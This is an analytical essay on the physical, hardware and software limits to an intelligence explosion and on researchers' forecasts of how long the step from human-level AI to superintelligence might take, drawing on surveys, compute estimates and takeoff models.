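- Intelligence per unit of resources has limits too. A perfect design still needs matter and energy, and our solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars.
- The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
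- The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computing power.
- Training data may lack knowledge that people can't easily put into words or that depends on context.
- The first system may have flaws that stop the process early. For example, an AI that can't tell good research ideas from bad ones might soon run out of improvements it can find.

Ord warns that an intelligence explosion could stop well below the limits of intelligence itself, though people who discuss one sometimes assume it would continue until it reached them. Ord also warns that different explosions might end at different levels.

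Even if growth stopped before a factor of a billion, AI could still be far above human ability. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* argues that even a small intellectual advantage can bring great power, and gives the Spanish conquistadors as an example. Disease and local allies also helped the conquistadors, so the example is weak evidence for that claim.

### How much power would a billion brains' worth of computing need?

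The hardware ceiling is the easiest to put numbers on. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The one he relied on most counts signals between brain cells:

1. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its cells.
2. Each synapse receives a signal about 0.1 to 1 times a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second in total.
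3. Reproducing the effect of one signal might take between 1 and 100 arithmetic operations.

That gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software, which could be very hard to create. He stressed that neuroscientists have reached no consensus and that a computer would also need enough memory and fast enough connections.

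If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, a billion brains do 10²⁴. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 of its current Rubin chips, which together do up to 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. About 1,430 such data centres would match a billion brains. They would hold 57 million chips and draw 143 gigawatts.

A billion brains' worth of computing would draw about 140 gigawatts, or 4.4% of the world's average electricity use in 2025. The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours that year, an average of about 3,265 gigawatts, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. The largest AI data centres now draw roughly a gigawatt each, so this much computing would take about 140 of them. A billion human brains, at 20 watts each, need 20 gigawatts, about a seventh as much as the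 chips.

Real workloads seldom reach a chip's peak speed, so the true figure might be two or three times as high. With 16-bit numbers, which are more precise, the same computing would need 625 gigawatts. But the uncertainty about the brain matters much more:

| Operations a second to match one brain | Power for a billion | Compared with world electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ (low end of Carlsmith's range) | 1.4 gigawatts | 0.04% |
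| 10¹⁵ (his central estimate) | 143 gigawatts | 4.4% |
| 10¹⁷ (high end) | 14,300 gigawatts | 4.4 times as much |
| 10²¹ (he gave less than a 10% chance that a brain needs more) | 143 million gigawatts | 44,000 times as much |

The last row would take about four-fifths of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

All these figures cover only running the software, not training it, and like Kurzweil's billion they measure a total quantity of thinking.

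### How much more efficient could chips become?

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how energy-efficient the present type of chip could become. Such chips lose energy mainly by switching transistors and charging the wires between them. The researchers worked out plausible minimums for the energy per switch, the number of switches per operation, the length of the wires and the voltage, and combined them in a simulation. Their central estimate was about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, with a typical error of a factor of five either way.

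Research has found that the efficiency of AI chips doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts the power draw of a Rubin chip at about 1.8 kilowatts. At that power, the chip is only about 1.6 times as efficient as the H100 for 16-bit numbers, so most of the 200-fold gain remains.

Energy isn't the main expense yet. Ho and colleagues calculated that the electricity to run an H100 for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price in 2023. But if chips keep getting cheaper, electricity will eventually set a minimum price for computing.

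A more basic limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing information produces heat. The minimum energy for each erased bit is:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits. The operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs only one, which erases eight bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. One joule could then power at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations.

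The next table applies these efficiencies to a billion brains' worth of computing. For the present type of chip, it uses Ho and colleagues' rule that an 8-bit operation needs four times as much energy as a 4-bit one.

| Efficiency | Operations per joule | Power for a billion brains' worth |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin data centre | 7 × 10¹² | 143 gigawatts |
| Human brain | 5 × 10¹³ | 20 gigawatts |
| Estimated ceiling for the present type of chip | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 850 megawatts |
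| Landauer's bound | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 33 kilowatts |
| Needed to run on the 20 watts of one brain | 5 × 10²² | 20 watts |

At the estimated efficiency ceiling for present chips, one of today's largest data centres could do the work of a billion brains. At Landauer's bound, which is more than four million times the efficiency of a Rubin data centre, the same work would take about as much power as eleven electric kettles. But no ordinary computer could do it on 20 watts, because that would require about 1,700 times the efficiency the bound allows.

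Landauer's bound applies only to operations that lose information. Reversible operations, whose inputs can always be worked out from their outputs, have no such minimum, as Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done with reversible operations. Engineers would have to redesign chips substantially to use them.

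Lloyd also calculated how fast one kilogram of matter could compute if all its energy went into computing. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to 2E ÷ (π × ħ) logical operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. By Einstein's formula, E = mc², a kilogram contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. If a Rubin chip weighs a kilogram and each of its 8-bit operations counts as a thousand logical ones, Lloyd's limit is about 3 × 10³¹ times the chip's speed.

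Lloyd did not guarantee that anyone would ever reach this limit. A computer at the limit would need to use the energy of a 21-megaton bomb in a controlled way, whereas in a real computer almost all of that energy stays in the mass of its particles. His result shows that the laws of physics don't rule out a billion-fold gain in computing, but we can learn very little from it about what engineers can build.

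### A billion times today's AI

The computing power of a billion brains is a fairly low target, because a single 100-megawatt Rubin data centre already matches 700,000 brains by Carlsmith's central estimate. A billion times all of today's AI computing power would be much harder to reach.

Davidson and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. They thought this share could rise about 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy supply by about 3,000. Together, these changes would allow 300,000 times as much computing. Chips 200 times as efficient would raise that to 60 million times, so reaching a billion with hardware alone would require a new type of chip or power stations in space. With chips near Landauer's bound, Earth's energy would allow a factor of about a trillion, and collecting the Sun's entire output would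 multiply that by about another billion.

Better software might be enough for a factor of a billion, even without new hardware. Davidson and colleagues estimated that software could become about 10¹³ times as efficient. They started with the roughly 10²⁴ operations that a human brain does while learning over a lifetime (about 10¹⁵ a second for 30 years). They guessed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹, so matching the brain's efficiency would bring a 100,000-fold gain. Better data and algorithms than the brain's might multiply that by 10⁴ to 10¹², for a total of 10⁹ to 10¹⁷.

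A billion is thus at the bottom of their range, which depends heavily on the guess about GPT-6. If that guess were replaced with Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, matching the brain would bring only a 500-fold gain, and the range would begin at five million. Davidson and colleagues called their work a rough research note, and it can't establish that software alone would be enough.

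Even if physics allows a factor of a billion, construction could delay it. The IEA expects world electricity use to grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. At that pace, a 3,000-fold increase would take about 220 years. AI and robots could speed up building, but *The industrial explosion* argues that physical production would start growing later than AI and grow more slowly, because machines will automate thinking before manual work. It estimates that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years. If chip and power production doubled at that rate, the 300,000-fold expansion would take 18 to 73 years.

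### Limits on speed

A shortage of factories limits how fast AI can grow, not necessarily how far. Ord separates these two kinds of limit, and they have very different effects on the wait for a billion:

| Limit | Growth once the limit takes effect | Time from human level to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ability can't exceed a million times human level | Levels off | Never |
| Ability can't double in less than three months | Exponential | At least 7.5 years |
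| Ability can't rise by more than 1,000 human levels a day | Linear | At least 2,700 years |

In the last row, growth is linear again. A fixed set of chip factories could make computing power grow this way, since they would add about the same number of chips every year.

Ord thinks the most likely speed limit is a minimum generation time. He considers it plausible that growth would accelerate from a human-paced exponential to a faster, machine-paced one, then level off at a ceiling. Growth could reach a factor of a billion before then, or the ceiling could prevent it. Measurements from the machine-paced phase wouldn't show which will happen, because they would look like the early years of the logistic table.

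### Problems that more thinking may not solve

Some tasks would stay hard on any hardware. Ord mentions chaotic systems, unbalanced games and the need for experiments. Bengio's exponential wall is another obstacle of this kind, and encryption is a good example of it. A 128-bit encryption key has 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer with the power of a billion brains, testing one key per operation, would need about 11 million years to try them all.

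A more intelligent machine might find a shortcut, since nobody has proved that breaking such a code requires anything like a full search. Mathematicians have proved that some other problems do require exponentially more work as they get larger. One example is playing perfectly in a version of chess where the board can be any size. A good approximate answer is often enough, though.

In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a billion times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 60 days. Real weather is even less predictable, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. More intelligence could improve the forecasting method, but it couldn't replace missing measurements.

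Experiments can also take a fixed amount of time. Suppose a ten-year project has nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for results. A team that thinks a billion times as fast finishes the thinking in about 0.3 seconds but still has to wait a year for the results. It could save time by choosing better experiments, or by simulating some of them if it already knows enough about the subject to do so accurately.

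Games show most clearly how more intelligence can stop helping. In noughts and crosses, two competent players always draw, so a superintelligence couldn't beat a careful child. In Connect Four, the first player can force a win, so even a perfect second player will lose to someone who has memorized the winning strategy. Chess also has a perfect strategy, although nobody knows it, and a player who never makes a mistake can't get better. The strongest engines usually draw with one another, so they may not have room to gain the 3,600 rating points that a billion-fold improvement would require.

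## How long do researchers expect the step to take?

Almost no researchers forecast when AI will be a billion times as intelligent as a person. They prefer to forecast events that people could recognise if they happened. Some ask when machines will be "vastly better" than people at every profession, or when superintelligence will arrive. Others ask how many years of ordinary progress AI could produce in one year. A forecast of two years and a forecast of thirty may therefore describe different events.

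The debate's older terms come from Bostrom's 2014 book, which called the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence a "takeoff". A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In his account, the speed of improvement equals the effort put into improving a system divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, the effort rises with its ability. Growth is then at least exponential unless recalcitrance rises too, so he thought a slow takeoff unlikely. Whether recalcitrance rises enough to prevent such growth is the same dispute as the one over r. His fast category is now the hardest to defend, given how long it takes to train a leading model.

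### What AI researchers expect

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled experts about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050. Bostrom's book also reports that respondents gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of its arrival and a 75% chance within 30 years.

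AI Impacts has since put similar questions to researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 of them in the 2023 round. Under the survey's stricter definition, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

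A few hundred respondents were then to assume that HLMI exists and give the chance that machines would soon be "vastly better than humans at all professions". The question counted machines that were vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. The table gives the median answers, with the number of respondents in brackets:

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI vastly better than humans 2 years after HLMI | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
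| AI vastly better than humans 30 years after HLMI | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |
| Explosive technological progress 2 years after HLMI | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Explosive technological progress 30 years after HLMI | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| Argument for an intelligence explosion broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |

A smooth curve fitted to the 2023 answers gives a 50% chance that the step happens within about 20 years of HLMI. The median researcher left a 40% chance that it would take more than 30 years or never happen.

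The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, objected that the 10% makes no sense. He argued that a machine that does everything better than people, with a completely different design, won't be only slightly better, so HLMI would be vastly better than people on its first day. The definition supports him, because HLMI arrives only when machines master the last and hardest task, and by then they would probably be far ahead at most others. The low figure suggests that many respondents had a vaguer idea of human-level AI. It's also odd to give a machine only a 10% chance of being vastly cheaper than a person after two years, when the price of matching an earlier AI result often falls much faster than that.

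The last row of the table concerns the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016, 29% of respondents thought this argument likely or quite likely to be correct, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Grace and colleagues concluded that the median researcher didn't expect such an acceleration but took the possibility seriously.

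Small changes in wording greatly changed some of the answers. People who named the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts can't have a track record on an event that has never happened. The figure of 60% within 30 years is therefore only a rough summary of opinion.

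AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives 2042 as the date for an even chance of HLMI, five years earlier than in 2023. The date for automating every occupation is 2098. The survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

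Between 2016 and 2023, the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved 14 years earlier, from 2061 to 2047. How long they expected the next step to take hardly changed. They had seen evidence that made them expect human-level AI sooner, but they had no machine beyond that level to study.

Some researchers think the step is already under way. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews, which defined artificial general intelligence as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual work. In the poll, 22.3% thought such a system already existed. Only 5.9% thought superintelligence already existed, and 12.7% thought it could take more than 25 years.

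### Squeezing years of progress into one

Surveys report a number without showing where it comes from. In the 2025 paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how much progress software improvements alone could bring once AI can do all AI research. They measured it in years of AI progress at the recent pace, counting gains from both hardware and software.

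The model has three uncertain inputs:

- **The initial speed-up.** Software progress becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast as it was with human researchers.
- **The returns to research effort.** They put r between 0.4 and 3.6 at the start, a range that includes most of the published estimates.
- **The distance to the limit.** Software could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before nothing more is left to gain.

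The initial speed-up determines how fast the first improvements come. As software approaches its limit, r falls, so even an explosion eventually slows down. Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different values and found about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

The midpoints of their ranges, measured in ratios, are a speed-up of 8 and an r of 1.2. If software efficiency had been doubling every eight months before automation, the first doubling afterwards would take one month, and each later one would take 0.89 times as long as the one before. If r never fell, thirty doublings would take about nine months.

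Their results also give a rough answer for a factor of a billion. If effective compute has been growing about fifteenfold a year, a billion-fold rise equals a little under eight years of progress at that rate. Their estimates put the chance of making that much progress in one year between 20% and 60%. But software efficiency may reach its limit first. If every power of ten between a million and 10¹⁶ is an equally likely limit, there is a 30% chance that software efficiency can't rise a billion-fold.

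Davidson and Houlden admit that these numbers depend heavily on guesswork. The range for r matters most, because it includes values that lead to explosions and values that lead to rapid slowdowns. Their estimate also holds computing power fixed, which makes it cautious, since companies would presumably keep adding chips.

### From superhuman researcher to superintelligence in months

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects the step to take less time. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within months. The group defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

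A supplement to the scenario shows how the group reached such a short estimate. The forecasters guessed that, without AI help, people would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, and another 95 years to get from there to superintelligence in every field. They then guessed that AI would speed up the work by a factor of 25 at the start, 250 at the middle stage and 2,000 at the end. If the pace rises smoothly between those values, the 114 years of work take about half a year.

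The group thought the step would take more than a century of human research. Its forecast is fast almost entirely because of the multipliers it applies to the pace of that research. If the multiplier stayed at 10, the step would take 11 years.

The group has changed its starting date more than once. According to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), early in 2026 it postponed its forecast date for superintelligence to 2034 because progress seemed slower than in the scenario. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their forecast only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They were relying less on METR's time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation of coding. They preferred to measure how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and extrapolate that trend.

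Three months later, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They define its arrival as roughly the point when a company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

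The new evidence came from four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of their old scenario.

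Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) gives good reasons for caution: METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's researchers published richer data and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but called for far more and better evidence.

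A speed-up of 1.7 is also far below 25. At a steady 1.7, the 114 years of research would take 67 years. The scenario depends on the speed-up continuing to grow, and a single measurement can't show that it will. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that forecasts should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He warned that small changes in the rate of acceleration can greatly change the date.

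In a small pilot study before these results, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions) whether the pace of AI progress would triple by 2029. The median expert gave about a 20% chance and the median superforecaster about 8%. METR's later range for Anthropic makes 8% look low, but it doesn't prove either group wrong, because it covers only one company and reaches a tripling only at its upper end.

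### A century of technology in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring about a century's worth of progress across technology, not only in AI, in less than ten years. That would be like developing antibiotics, nuclear weapons, spaceflight and the internet within one decade.

Their argument compares two growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that AI's research effort grows more than 25-fold a year, because companies build more computers and software makes better use of them. AI's contribution is small at first, so its growth barely affects the total. Once it matches the human contribution, total effort begins to grow at close to AI's rate.

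Extra research effort brings diminishing returns, but AI's effort would grow fast enough to speed up progress anyway. If progress rises only with the square root of effort, making technology advance ten times as fast requires a hundred times the effort, which would take about 17 months if effort grew 25-fold a year. The estimate is much less certain for fields that depend on slow experiments or new factories, and it would be wrong if AI's research effort stopped growing soon after matching that of people.

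The AI Impacts surveys asked about nearly the same event, a dramatic increase in the pace of technological progress. Their example was a tenfold increase, which would fit a century of progress into a decade. The median researcher gave a dramatic increase an 80% chance of happening within 30 years of HLMI, but only a 20% chance within two years. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore differ from the median researcher mainly about how soon the acceleration would start.

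### Why some expect decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with both the question and the fast answers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect its economic effects to unfold over decades. After a method is invented, people still have to build products, learn to use them, and reorganise their work around them. In risky fields such as medicine, safety rules slow all of this down.

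That argument is about how long AI would take to change the world, not how long a laboratory would take to build a more capable system. A quick technical step and slow social change could both happen. The dispute is whether very capable AI could remove the obstacles itself. Experts on a long-running Forecasting Research Institute panel are closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The median member expected AI by 2040 to be comparable to a "technology of the century", which would be an enormous change but not an unprecedented one.

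Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can get far above human level in many kinds of work. They accept that machines can far outperform people at chess, but they expect trained humans with simple tools to stay close to the best AI at forecasting world events or persuading people, because the difficulty of these tasks comes from the world rather than from the limits of the human brain. If they are right, machines will never be a billion times better than people at forecasting.

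The economist Robin Hanson, another critic of sudden takeoffs, argues that useful abilities come from many separate tools and insights developed by many firms, so no single system is likely to get far ahead of the rest. He expects growth across the whole economy.

Gradual growth could still be fast. In 2000, Hanson fitted a series of exponential phases to economic history. The world economy doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth in each new phase was roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as in the one before. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every one to two weeks. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy run by computer emulations of human brains, he used a doubling time of about a month. Thirty such doublings would take two and a half years. The forecast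 of a third jump rests on only two earlier ones, which is very little evidence.

Hanson expected reaching human level to take much longer. He asked AI researchers how much of the distance to human ability their own field had covered in the past 20 years, and they typically answered 5% to 10%. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries. This estimate is a straight-line extrapolation made before the recent progress in language models, and it covers only the time needed to reach human level.

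### Does anyone expect a billion years?

The forecasts run from months to decades, but they differ as much in their targets as in their times:

| Source | What it forecasts | Time or chance | Premise behind the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher of Grace and colleagues | AI vastly better than people at all professions | 10% within 2 years of HLMI, 60% within 30 | Personal judgement |
| Davidson and Houlden | More than 3 years of AI progress in one | 60% | r starts between 0.4 and 3.6 |
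| Davidson and Houlden | More than 10 years of AI progress in one | 20% | The same, with enough room for software to improve |
| *AI 2027* | From superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence | About half a year | AI speeds up research 25-fold, then up to 2,000-fold |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century of technological progress | Under 10 years | AI's research effort keeps growing about 25-fold a year |
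| Hanson | One doubling of the economy | About a month | The next phase of growth resembles earlier jumps |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI transforms the economy | Decades | Adoption sets the pace |

None of these forecasters argues that the step would take anywhere near a billion years. The longest period any of them gives for the step itself is Bostrom's "decades or centuries", which he thought unlikely. A billion years is two million times longer than even five centuries. Many sceptics think that machines will never get far beyond people in some kinds of work, which is a claim about a limit rather than about timing.

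The models can still produce very long estimates. Davidson and Houlden's lowest values are a speed-up of 2 and an r of 0.4. With those values, and with software that had been doubling in efficiency every eight months, thirty doublings would take more than six trillion years if nobody added any computers.
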